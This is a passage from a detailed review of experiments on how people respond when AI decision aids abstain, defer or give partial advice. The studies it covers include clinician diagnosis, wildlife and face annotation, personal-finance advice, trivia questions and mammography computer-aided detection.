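Jabbour and colleagues also used the correct diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, which no real tool can do. They did this so that the flaws of a particular abstention method would not affect the results, but it probably makes abstention look more beneficial than it would be in a hospital, where a tool would withhold more correct scores and show more wrong ones. This is less of a problem for the finding on undertreatment, because clinicians saw the same message whatever the reason for it. Still, a real tool would defer on different patients, and clinicians who used it for months might learn what its deferrals tend to mean, whereas those in the experiment saw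 deferrals on only three patients.

The estimates are also imprecise. Because the first three patients were drawn at random from all 45, each clinician made on average fewer than two no-AI decisions about affected conditions. The 95 per cent confidence interval for treatment accuracy with deferrals ran from 40 to 69 per cent. The difference between 55 per cent with deferrals and 62 per cent without AI was not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with either no loss of accuracy or a large one.

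The figure of 55 per cent may be too low. When the tool deferred, clinicians made the right decision for 58 per cent of patients who needed treatment and 59 per cent of those who did not, so their overall accuracy should lie between 58 and 59 per cent. The published rates are estimates from statistical models rather than simple counts, which may be why they are inconsistent.

Jabbour and colleagues report in an appendix that, because of a flaw in how the survey selected cases, some clinicians saw the same patient twice, first without AI and then with it. These clinicians may have remembered their earlier answer, but the results did not change when the researchers repeated the analysis without the second encounters.

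Experience with decision-support tools may reduce the harm from deferrals. Among the 181 clinicians who said that they had never used such a tool in practice, missed treatments rose from 30 per cent without AI to 43 per cent with deferrals. Among the 78 who had used one, missed treatments rose only from 35 to 37 per cent, and treatment accuracy was 61 per cent both without AI and with deferrals. Perhaps clinicians learn from using these tools that a missing score is not a negative result.

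However, the group that saw deferrals included only 37 experienced clinicians, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. The experienced clinicians were also older, more likely to be men, and more likely to be physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Profession alone probably does not explain the difference, because missed treatments rose by 11 percentage points among physicians and 10 points in the other professions.

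Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may read a deferral as a sign that the condition is absent, or may think more readily of the diagnoses whose scores they can see. Their results do not show which explanation is right. Clinicians in the deferral group had to identify the correct meaning of a deferral before they could continue, which is some evidence against a misreading. But a person can know the correct definition and still feel reassured when there is no warning. Testing a version of the tool that withheld all three scores for a patient could help separate the explanations. If clinicians still undertreated, visible scores could not be the cause.

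### Why the two experiments might differ

The two experiments differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell why people responded differently. For example, the wildlife model abstained on whole images, while the medical model withheld some scores and showed others. The visible scores may have drawn clinicians' attention away from the missing diagnosis, which could not have happened in the wildlife experiment.

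Bondi and colleagues compared disclosed abstention with undisclosed abstention, whereas Jabbour and colleagues compared disclosed abstention with no AI, so their results could both be true of the same tool. If clinicians missed 31 per cent of treatments without AI, 42 per cent when the tool said it had deferred and 50 per cent when the row was simply missing, disclosure would help, but clinicians would still do worse than without the tool. Neither experiment included all three situations.

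The wildlife participants may also have become more reluctant to report an animal when they saw the note, as the clinicians became more reluctant to diagnose. Bondi and colleagues do not report missed animals and false alarms separately, so their results cannot rule this out.

The participants also differed in expertise. Clinicians have training and habits that guide when they treat, while most members of the public have little experience with camera-trap images. The clinicians rated patients as slightly more difficult when the tool deferred (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4) than without AI (1.17). Deferrals may have made participants concentrate harder on the wildlife images, but if they had the same effect on the clinicians, this did not prevent the extra missed treatments. The medical decisions would have had much higher stakes in real life, but no patient or animal depended on the answers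 in either experiment.

No replication of either experiment seems to have appeared as a preprint. Wolczynski and colleagues wrote in 2026 that only a small literature had begun to examine how users respond when an AI abstains.

*Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023) studied 78 professional annotators who marked faces in videos to protect people's privacy. A single missed face can reveal someone's identity. One group worked alone. A second had a "restrained" AI that marked only faces it had detected with high confidence, and a third had a "zealous" AI that also marked doubtful ones. The restrained AI abstained from part of a case whenever it left a doubtful face unmarked, and nothing on the screen showed that it had done so.

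Both groups with AI did better work than the group without it. But annotators with the zealous AI found more of the faces than those with the restrained AI, and were faster, averaging 0.73 hours per 30-second video compared with 0.91. So showing doubtful suggestions helped here, whereas it made people less accurate on the wildlife images. This may be because suggested faces are easier to check. Once a box draws attention to part of the picture, most people can see whether it contains a face, but they may be unable to tell whether a grey shape in the grass is an antelope, even after looking for a minute.

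Annotators could also correct a false suggestion much more quickly than a missing one. They could delete a wrong series of boxes with two clicks, but to add a missing face they might have to adjust a box across many frames. The zealous AI's advantage could disappear where false suggestions are burdensome to check, for example if each one leads to a biopsy. The two AIs also used different tracking software, and Xu and colleagues had designed the zealous one specifically for human reviewers, so its advantage may not come only from the doubtful faces.

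In a pilot study, Xu and colleagues labelled the AI's suggestions "Certain" or "Uncertain", but they dropped the labels because these complicated the task and confused the annotators. This suggests that disclosing more about the AI's uncertainty is not always better when users have to process that information many times an hour.

### Evidence without a recommendation

A tool can also withhold its recommendation in every case and show only evidence or reasons. Miller proposed one version of this, "evaluative AI", in 2023. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that such a system gives evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. For the breathless patient, it might list the findings for and against pneumonia and leave the conclusion to the doctor. Its supporters hope that users will think about the evidence rather than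 just accept or reject an answer.

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested a simple form of partial abstention with questions about food. Participants saw two meals and decided which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or protein. In the first experiment, a simulated AI recommended a meal and gave a reason. In the third, it gave only the reason, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat", and participants had to work out which meal the reason supported.

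Both kinds of help improved decisions. With reasons alone, participants improved on their first answers by 0.42 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.16 on questions without AI help. They also learned from the reasons. When they later answered a question about the same nutritional fact without the AI, they improved by 0.34, compared with 0.14 when they had received no explanation before. A second sample of 270 people showed the same pattern. Participants who received a recommendation along with the reason did not show this learning, even when they had to give their own answer first.

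This is encouraging for evidence-only advice, but the task was easy. The AI was always right, and a reason that mentions avocado nearly reveals the answer when only one of the two meals contains it. A doctor with several possible diagnoses and a page of laboratory results must do much more to get from evidence to a decision. Gajos and Mamykina tested reasons alone and reasons with a recommendation in separate experiments, so the comparison is indirect. People who enjoy mental effort learned more from the reasons (0.39) than people who do not (0.26).

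In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested evidence-only advice with 35 clinicians trained in emergency trauma care. The clinicians watched simulated cases and decided whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or a neurosurgical intervention. They heard a spoken report of about 90 seconds and then had 30 seconds to finish their answers. For some patients they had no AI. For others, an AI display organised the findings during the report, either with no recommendation or with one for each decision at the end. The recommendations were right 75 per cent of the time.

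| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendation against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendation against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that the first kind of support in the row was associated with more correct decisions. Only the second comparison is statistically significant. The direct comparison between the two displays does not establish that evidence alone is unhelpful or that clinicians need a recommendation. The study included so few clinicians that it could have missed a useful benefit from the evidence alone.

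The timing of the answers also casts doubt on how much the recommendations contributed. Clinicians settled most of their answers during the report, before any recommendation appeared. These early answers were right 64 per cent of the time in cases that would later show a recommendation and 55 per cent in cases with information alone. Some of this gap arises because clinicians later corrected wrong answers, which then no longer counted as early ones. But they switched from a wrong to a right answer after a correct recommendation in only 15 of 306 decisions, so part of the difference between the displays probably has another cause, such as chance.

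Clinicians also disagreed about whether they wanted recommendations. Eighteen said they had considered them, and one found it useful to stop and think when the AI disagreed, even if the AI was wrong. Twelve ignored them, several because they thought the recommendations lacked nuance. A tool that gives only evidence might suit the twelve better, but the study did not test whether they made better decisions with it.

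More recent work often adds evidence to a recommendation instead of replacing it. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, measured how much people used an AI's predictions when these came with evidence and explanations. This measurement does not show whether people decide better without the prediction.

Evidence-only advice could also mislead people by omitting evidence. A display that lists four signs of heart failure but omits the one sign of pneumonia may lead a doctor to the wrong treatment, even though it makes no recommendation. The experiments on meals and trauma care did not test this. Gajos and Mamykina gave participants only correct and relevant reasons, and Mastrianni and colleagues used a display that repeated findings clinicians had just heard in the spoken report.

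## Experiments on accepting and rejecting advice after errors, after abstentions and at higher stakes

People may be less willing to follow a tool's advice, even when it is good, if the tool got the previous case wrong or gave no advice on it. Developers hope that abstaining will preserve users' trust by preventing errors, but this works only if users mind an abstention less than an error.

### What errors cost an algorithm

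In the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They used data on real applicants, such as test scores and interview ratings, to forecast how each later ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. One group first saw how accurate the model's forecasts were for 15 applicants, another saw how accurate their own were, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for ten more applicants.

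People's forecasts had 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model's in the three admissions experiments. They had 90 to 97 per cent more error in two online experiments, where 410 and 1,036 participants ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Among those who saw results for both the model and a human forecaster, 83 per cent saw the model do better, and even they were less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it perform. That last difference was not statistically significant in the smaller airline experiment.

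Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger airline experiment to replicate the first one, because some similar studies before that had given weaker results. They found the effect again, even among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast. Of these, 63 per cent chose the model if they had not seen it perform, and 55 per cent if they had.

Some of the confidence people lost in the model had been unwarranted. In the larger airline experiment, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, while those who had seen its results expected 15. It actually ranked six perfectly. People's expectations of themselves also fell with experience, from 17 states to eight, so those who had seen the model's results still expected it to do about twice as well as they would. A more realistic estimate of the model's accuracy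 therefore does not fully explain why they avoided it.

### Why other experiments find a preference for algorithms

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received an estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164) and guessed again. Some participants read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others read that it was the average guess of people in an earlier study. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged people's guesses.

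The measure was

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

Someone who first estimates 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 and moves to 152 has gone 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, a weight of 0.45. The average weight was 0.45 when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's and 0.30 when the same advice was labelled as other people's. Logg and colleagues found the same preference when people forecast the popularity of songs and guessed whom a stranger would find attractive. The researchers they asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected people to prefer human advice.

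These results are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues because the people guessing weights had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the admissions experiment, people who had seen no results were also more confident in the model than in themselves, with averages of 3.04 for the model and 2.70 for themselves on a five-point scale. Among people who had seen only the model's results, average confidence in it was 2.49. People seem to start with a favourable view of algorithms and lose it after seeing them make mistakes.

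Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm with another adviser, while most of the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues compared it with the participant's own judgement. People discount nearly everyone's advice, typically moving only 30 to 35 per cent of the way towards it, so a person who rejects an algorithm may simply prefer their own opinion. Logg and colleagues found a weaker preference for the algorithm when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. But a preference for one's own opinion cannot explain the effect of errors, because seeing the model err also made people less willing to use it when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

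Logg and colleagues found that professionals who make forecasts regularly relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. So people who make high-stakes decisions for a living may be the least likely to accept a tool's advice.

### Giving users some control

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, looked for a way to make people more willing to use an imperfect model. They asked 288 people to forecast students' percentiles on a maths test and told them the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32 per cent chose the model. That share was 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 per cent when they could overrule ten of the 20 forecasts.

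People were more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the adjustment allowed hardly mattered. In an online experiment with 816 people, 47 per cent chose a model they could not adjust. The figure was 71 per cent when they could adjust it by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68 per cent when they could adjust it by up to 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can make little difference to a model that is off by 17.5. In a further experiment, people used the model for ten forecasts before choosing how to make the next ten. Those who had been able to adjust its forecasts were more willing to use it again and did not lose confidence in it when it erred.

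However, more freedom did not always improve forecasts. When people ranked states by number of airline passengers, those who could overrule ten of the model's forecasts by any amount were more likely to choose the model than those who could not change its forecasts, but their final forecasts were no more accurate. Those who could adjust every forecast by up to five ranks made more accurate forecasts.

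A person who can overrule half of a model's forecasts decides half of the cases alone, as they would with a tool that abstains on half. But the person chooses which forecasts to overrule, whereas they have no say in which cases the tool abstains on. These experiments therefore do not show that abstaining makes a tool more acceptable.

### What abstentions do to later advice

Wolczynski and colleagues tested this more directly. They recruited 600 people online and analysed data from the 455 who passed checks on attention and understanding of the instructions. Participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants picked an option, read the AI's message, and then kept or changed their answer.

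The 242 people in the abstention group read beforehand that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. The 213 people in the control group read that it would advise every time. The experiment then had three stages:

| Decisions | Abstention group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The AI confirms good answers and corrects poor ones | The same |
| 3 to 6 | The same, except for two decisions on which the message is "No advice available." | The same, except for two decisions on which the AI recommends the good option the participant has not chosen |
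| 7 and 8 | The AI always recommends a good option the participant has not chosen | The same |

The computer chose the two exceptional decisions at random, so the abstentions were unrelated to how useful the advice would have been, although participants had reason to think otherwise.

Wolczynski and colleagues measured how often people switched to the recommended option on the last two decisions. The researchers counted 115 participants as experts because they had rated their own financial skills highly.

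| Advice accepted on the last two decisions | Control group | Abstention group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

With the two rows combined, acceptance was about 64 per cent in both groups, so on average the abstentions did not make people less willing to accept later advice. A company that tested such a tool on all its users together might conclude that abstaining made no difference. The average could differ in another population, because the researchers recruited extra people with either a lot of financial experience or very little.

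To find out whether experts really responded differently, Wolczynski and colleagues used a logistic regression:

log-odds of accepting = β₀ + β₁(abstention) + β₂(expert) + β₃(abstention × expert).

The odds of accepting are the share who accept divided by the share who do not. Among experts, the odds were 0.62 in the control group and 1.14 in the abstention group, or 1.8 times as high. Among everyone else, the odds were 2.76 and 2.13, or about 0.8 times as high. The interaction term β₃ measures the difference between these two effects. Its estimate was 0.888 (p = 0.027), so the ratio for experts was about 2.4 times the ratio for everyone else. The estimate was 1.047 (p = 0.016) after adjustment for factors such as participants' confidence in their first answers. Wolczynski and colleagues had registered their prediction of this difference in advance.

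The test is good evidence that abstention affected the two groups differently, but it does not establish that acceptance rose among experts or fell among non-experts. The fall among non-experts was not statistically significant, and the published standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.07 for the rise among experts. The result also depends somewhat on who counts as an expert, since the interaction was smaller and no longer significant with either of two lower cut-offs for self-rated skill.

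Abstention seems to have kept experts' acceptance of advice from falling rather than raised it. When their first answer was wrong, experts in the two groups accepted advice at similar rates before the random exceptions began (61 per cent in the abstention group and 57 per cent in the control group). Afterwards, acceptance was 67 per cent in the abstention group and 41 per cent in the control group.

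The abstentions also led to fewer good answers during decisions three to six, an effect that the last two decisions do not capture. Before the AI's messages, both groups had about the same share of good answers. Afterwards, 91 per cent of the control group's answers were good, compared with 83 per cent of the abstention group's. We should expect this gap when a tool that is always right withholds advice at random. Abstaining would do less harm if a real tool withheld mostly bad advice.

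### Does abstention relieve a burden or a contradiction?

Wolczynski and colleagues think that experts find it tiring to keep comparing an AI's advice with their own judgement, and that abstentions give them a rest. In a survey at the end, experts in the abstention group reported less mental burden than those in the control group (2.14 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Among everyone else, the average was 2.81 in both groups. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a hospital field study by Lebovitz and colleagues that makes the idea plausible. Radiologists in two of the three departments studied found the AI's input so demanding that they stopped using it.

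But burden explains little of the result. In the researchers' analysis, lower burden raised acceptance among experts by about 2.3 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 6.2), out of a total difference of 15.1 points between the two groups of experts. Participants also rated their burden after the last decision, so accepting the advice may have made the task feel easier.

Another explanation is that the control group grew tired of being contradicted. Where the abstention group saw "No advice available.", the control group saw a recommendation to choose something else, usually after giving a good answer. Over the first six decisions, the AI disagreed with people in the control group about three times on average, and with people in the abstention group about once. An expert who was confident in a good answer might well have thought the recommendation was a mistake, since nothing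 on the screen indicated that both options were good.

Wolczynski and colleagues checked whether experts in the control group accepted less advice if they had met more disagreement, and found no relationship. They conclude that contradiction does not explain the effect, but the check is weak, partly because it used only 55 people. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.53 in the log-odds of acceptance per extra disagreement to a rise of about 0.50. The control group met about two more disagreements than the abstention group, which could have lowered its log-odds by as much as 1.1, more than the difference of about 0.6 to be explained among experts.

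The second is that the number of disagreements was not randomly assigned within the control group. Everyone in it faced two disagreements by design, and any others came from giving a poor first answer. The people who faced the most disagreement had therefore made the most mistakes, and they may have had more reason to welcome advice. This could hide any irritation people felt at being contradicted.

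If experts saw the contradictory advice as wrong, the experiment compared abstentions with apparent errors, and its results suggest that abstentions reduce experts' trust in a tool less than errors do. If they did not, the experiment doesn't show how errors affect trust, because the AI never gave bad advice. An experiment could settle this by adding two groups, one that receives clearly wrong advice on the two exceptional decisions and one that receives advice confirming a good answer. If abstention relieves experts of a burden, those who saw the AI abstain should accept more advice afterwards than those whose answers it confirmed.

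Defining experts by how they rated themselves also limits how far the results apply to doctors or pilots. Participants' opinion of their own skill predicted how they responded to abstention, but their actual accuracy did not. Wolczynski and colleagues expect professionals to respond like the self-rated experts, because professionals tend to be confident. But a confident amateur hypothetically choosing a credit card in a 15-minute survey may not behave like a cardiologist who has worked with a tool for a year.

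### When an AI's answer replaces "I don't know"

People can abstain too. A doctor who is unsure can order another test or ask a colleague, and this may be the best decision when a mistake would be serious. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still abstain when an AI offers an answer.

Across five experiments, 3,132 people each answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, so following it could not be a sensible way to save effort. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions without AI and 6 per cent when they could consult it. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent.

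The next three experiments added payments for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The second and third of these experiments reminded people of the payments at every question, and the third also displayed the AI's answer automatically.

| Experiment and outcome | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, no money | AI, money |
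|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: declined to answer | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| First: correct | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Second: declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Second: correct | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Third: declined to answer | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Third: correct | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

AI advice led people to answer more questions but give fewer correct answers overall, so some people must have given up correct answers of their own. It also made people more confident. In the first of these experiments, when no money was involved, average confidence was 30 out of 100 for people with no AI and 76 for people who could consult it.

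Under these payments, people should answer only when they are more likely to be right than wrong. In the second experiment, people with money at stake but no AI were right on 27 per cent of questions and wrong on 32 per cent, which works out to a loss of about 3 cents over six questions. People with both money at stake and AI were right on 16 per cent and wrong on 76 per cent, a loss of about 36 cents.

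Money made people more careful with the AI. They consulted it on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in the first experiment, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the second. They also gave more correct answers, but still declined far fewer questions than people without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people say "I don't know" more often and that AI would weaken this effect. They found no significant interaction between money and AI in any of the three experiments and concluded that the two acted largely independently. That conclusion depends on measuring the effect in percentage points. In the second experiment, money raised the share of declined questions by similar amounts without AI (9 points) and with it (6 points). In proportional terms, however, money raised the share by about a quarter without AI and roughly quadrupled it with AI. Neither measure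 supports the prediction that AI would weaken the effect of money.

A tool that withholds unreliable answers may leave its users freer to admit uncertainty. These experiments do not test this directly, because the AI never abstained and the comparison group had no AI. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who saw a deferral missed more treatments than they had without AI, so people may respond differently to an abstaining tool than to having no tool.

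### How far small payments stand in for real danger

Participants could gain or lose at most 60 cents on the film questions. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that larger payments, or a threat to people's reputation, might have changed behaviour more. In the forecasting experiments, the maximum bonus ranged from 50 cents online to $10 in the laboratory.

Size is not the only difference. In the film experiments, a wrong answer cost exactly as much as a right one earned. If a correct answer gains *G* and a wrong one loses *L*, it pays to answer only when the chance of being right is above

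*L* / (*G* + *L*).

If a right answer earns 10 cents, a wrong answer loses 10 cents and "I don't know" earns nothing, people gain on average by answering only when their chance of being right is above 50 per cent. If a wrong answer lost 40 cents, this threshold would be 80 per cent, and people ought to say "I don't know" much more often. Researchers could cheaply reproduce this feature of dangerous decisions, even if they cannot reproduce the danger. They could also charge people for declining, since a patient may get worse while a doctor waits for another test.

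The rules for earning a bonus, apart from its size, can change how much people rely on an algorithm. In one of the admissions experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues offered everyone the same maximum bonus, but paid some people for each forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth and others under stricter rules. Those with the easier target were more confident in their own forecasts and less likely to choose the model.

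Responsibility may matter more than money in some professions. Marcoccia and colleagues cite work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in which people who were accountable for their accuracy relied less on an automated aid and made fewer commission errors. Pilots and doctors are accountable in this sense for every decision, but they may also have to justify ignoring a tool that turns out to be right, which could make them rely on it more.

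The film experiments also cannot show whether higher stakes make people better at judging advice or just more suspicious of it. The AI was nearly always wrong, so people who trusted it less were bound to do better, but the same suspicion would make them do worse with a tool that is usually right. To tell the two apart, an experiment would have to mix good and bad advice and check whether people with more at stake reject only the bad advice.

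## Medical image reading and the effect of an unmarked image

Many radiologists who screen women for breast cancer use software that gives advice on only part of what they see. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first such program for mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) in 1998. By 2012, US radiologists were using such programs with 83 per cent of digital screening mammograms, according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* (Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker, 2019).

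Computer-aided detection (CAD) software scans an image and marks areas that might contain cancer. Radiologists generally examine the image on their own first, then look at the marks and decide whether to recall the woman. A mark only means that one spot deserves a second look, and the unmarked areas may still contain a cancer.

### Cancers that the software failed to mark

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) studied what readers do when the software misses a cancer. The study used R2 ImageChecker, which marked about 90 per cent of cancers in an earlier evaluation but also put an average of two marks on each woman's images. Since most women have no cancer, most marks were false alarms.

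The readers had already used the program in a British trial. They were told to study the films in the usual way before looking at the marks, and they had seen examples of harmless features that the program tends to mark. The instruction implies that an unmarked image also needs a full reading, but Alberdi and colleagues mention no explicit warning that it might contain cancer.

Twenty readers from three screening centres read mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, with the help of a computer program that marks suspicious areas. The researchers chose cancers that the program handled badly. It marked only 10 of them correctly, marked the wrong place on 11 and put no marks on the other 9. The readers did so poorly that the researchers recruited another 19 to read the same images without the program.

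| Share of correct decisions | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only elsewhere (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy women with marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy women with no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

Readers with CAD recalled fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. They also recalled fewer healthy women whose images had no marks, as we would expect if they took the missing marks as a sign that the image was normal.

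However, the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Readers without CAD also recalled more of the correctly marked cancers, by 9 points, although that difference was not statistically significant. They may have been more willing to recall women in general. Subtracting those 9 points from the 25-point difference for unmarked cancers leaves 16 points. Greater expertise is a less likely explanation, since only six of the 19 readers without CAD were radiologists, compared with 12 of the 20 with it.

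Some of the cancers may also have been impossible to see. Six experienced readers reviewed the images after learning where the cancers were, and the researchers used their comments to class six cancers as probably undetectable. With those six excluded, readers recalled 33 per cent of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54 per cent without it. Four of the excluded cancers had no marks, and the published rates imply that readers without CAD recalled these four about a third of the time, so some may have been visible.

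The readers' earlier experience probably made things worse. In the image sets they saw during the trial, between 8 and 25 per cent of the unmarked images contained a cancer. In the new set, 33 per cent did, and nobody told the readers that the program would perform worse. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the program had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because fewer were distracting.

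### Missed in the search, or seen and dismissed

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could lead to a missed cancer. A reader may search an unmarked image less thoroughly and never notice the cancer. Or she may notice something ambiguous, see that the program has not marked it, and decide that it is harmless. In the second case, she is using the program to interpret what she has found, which its designers did not intend.

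A study that tracked radiologists' eyes provides some evidence for the first explanation. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers detected a median of 71 per cent of cancers without misleading AI suggestions and 39 per cent when the AI gave false-negative ones. They also looked at the false-negative cases fewer times and for less time. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes the test set as 60 mammograms, 14 with false-negative AI results and 14 with false-positive ones. Less looking suggests a less thorough search, but a reader who saw a shadow and quickly dismissed it would also have looked at it for less time.

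*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) provides evidence that fits the second explanation. Three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and at least six weeks later with it. Two radiologists read each woman's images separately, and if either suspected cancer, two of the three discussed the case and decided whether to recall her. The AI gave every woman a score and marked the location of any finding that scored at least 10 out of 100.

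| Reading | Cancers recalled | Healthy women not recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, without AI | 61% | 98% |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 86% |

With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had recalled without it, and recalled 16 that they had missed without it. But they also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. The value of d′ calculated from these rates, which measures how well readers distinguish ill from healthy people, was 1.33 without AI and 1.75 with it. The AI therefore helped the radiologists tell the two groups apart, even though they found fewer cancers.

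In the separate readings, the radiologists together withdrew 168 suspicions of cancer and added only six. They had rated 161 of the 168 as a 3 on a five-point scale, which suggests that the AI mostly settled cases they were already unsure about. The woman had cancer in 57 of the 168.

The radiologists read with AI only in the second session, so practice could have contributed to the change. We also can't be sure that they noticed the same abnormality both times. But ordinary inconsistency between two readings should have produced a more even mix of new and withdrawn suspicions, whereas the radiologists withdrew 28 for every one they added.

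### How a test set changes its readers

The radiologists in this study recalled a third of the healthy women when they worked without AI, while those who had originally screened the same women recalled 2 per cent. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study's readers gradually realised, without being told, that cancer was common in the set, and became more willing to recall women. The original readers also had earlier images and patients' histories, which would have helped them recognise harmless features.

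Most reader studies include a much higher proportion of cancers than a screening clinic would see, because otherwise radiologists would have to read thousands of images to see a few dozen cancers. This also distorts the balance between benefits and harms. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the AI spared about three healthy women a recall for each cancer it caused readers to miss. If 6 women in 1,000 had cancer and the readers' error rates stayed the same, it would spare about 500 for each missed cancer. This is not a forecast, because the study's readers recalled a third of healthy women, which radiologists in a real clinic would never do.

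Readers in reader studies also know that no patient will suffer from a mistake. These studies can show that a missing mark changes decisions, because every reader sees the same images and the researchers know which women have cancer. The studies are less useful for predicting how many cancers a screening programme would miss.

### What radiologists infer from a negative result

Radiologists may rely on unmarked images because they overestimate what a negative result proves. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) gave 28 radiologists the share of women with cancer, the share of cancers the software detects, its false-alarm rate and its result for one mammogram. Without seeing any images, the radiologists estimated the chance that the woman had cancer.

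Participants overestimated the probability that a woman had cancer by 30 percentage points on average. Their answers did not differ significantly whether 0.5 or 5 per cent of women had cancer, an error known as base-rate neglect. They overestimated the probability even when the software had found nothing, including when the software never missed a cancer and the correct answer was therefore zero.

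The radiologists also ignored the false-alarm rate when the result was negative, although it affects how informative a negative result is. Suppose 5 per cent of women have cancer and the software detects 95 per cent of cancers. If it gives false alarms for 5 per cent of healthy women, a woman with a negative result has a 0.3 per cent chance of cancer. If it gives false alarms for 95 per cent of them, it flags healthy and ill women equally often, so a woman with a negative result still has a 5 per cent chance.

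Branch and colleagues found no significant difference between answers about software that missed no cancers and answers about software that missed 5 per cent of them. The correct answers for the two differed by at most 5 percentage points, so the test was too weak to establish that respondents neglected the miss rate.

These results weaken the explanation that radiologists miss unmarked cancers because they consciously believe a negative result rules cancer out. When asked to estimate the probability of cancer after a negative result, they overestimated it. But radiologists are not used to estimating a probability from four figures, and how they do so may have little to do with how a missing mark affects their search of an image.

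### Saying nothing or saying "absent"

Another possibility is that marks draw readers' attention away from the rest of the image. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the marks with a written message beside the image, which should remove this effect. They tested four versions on 152 people with no medical expertise, who took part for university course credit.

| Wording | Message on suspicious images only | Message on every image |
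|---|---|---|
| Definite | "Cancer Present" or nothing | "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Absent" |
| Tentative | "Cancer Likely" or nothing | "Cancer Likely" or "Cancer Not Likely" |

Each participant saw one version and judged 300 mammograms. The researchers had edited a cancer into 30 of them. The software correctly flagged 20 of these cancers and missed the other ten. It also wrongly flagged a cancer on 90 of the 270 healthy images.

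Participants still relied on the software. Overall, they missed more cancers when it failed to announce them and raised more false alarms when it wrongly announced one. When every image had a message, the difference in misses between announced and unannounced cancers was larger, and participants missed more cancers overall. About 5 per cent of images had a cancer whether they were marked "Cancer Absent" or had no message, so an explicit all-clear seems to be more misleading than silence even when it contains no more information.

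The difference between announced and unannounced cancers was larger with "present" than with "likely", but the wording did not significantly change the total number of misses or affect false alarms. Participants missed the fewest cancers with the version that said "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the others, and Patterson and Kunar recommend testing it in clinics.

Oddly, the group that saw either "Cancer Likely" or no message missed more of the cancers that the software flagged than of those it did not, and Patterson and Kunar cannot explain why. This group's results contribute both to the apparent advantage of no message over an explicit all-clear and to the smaller difference with tentative wording, so a replication would be worthwhile.

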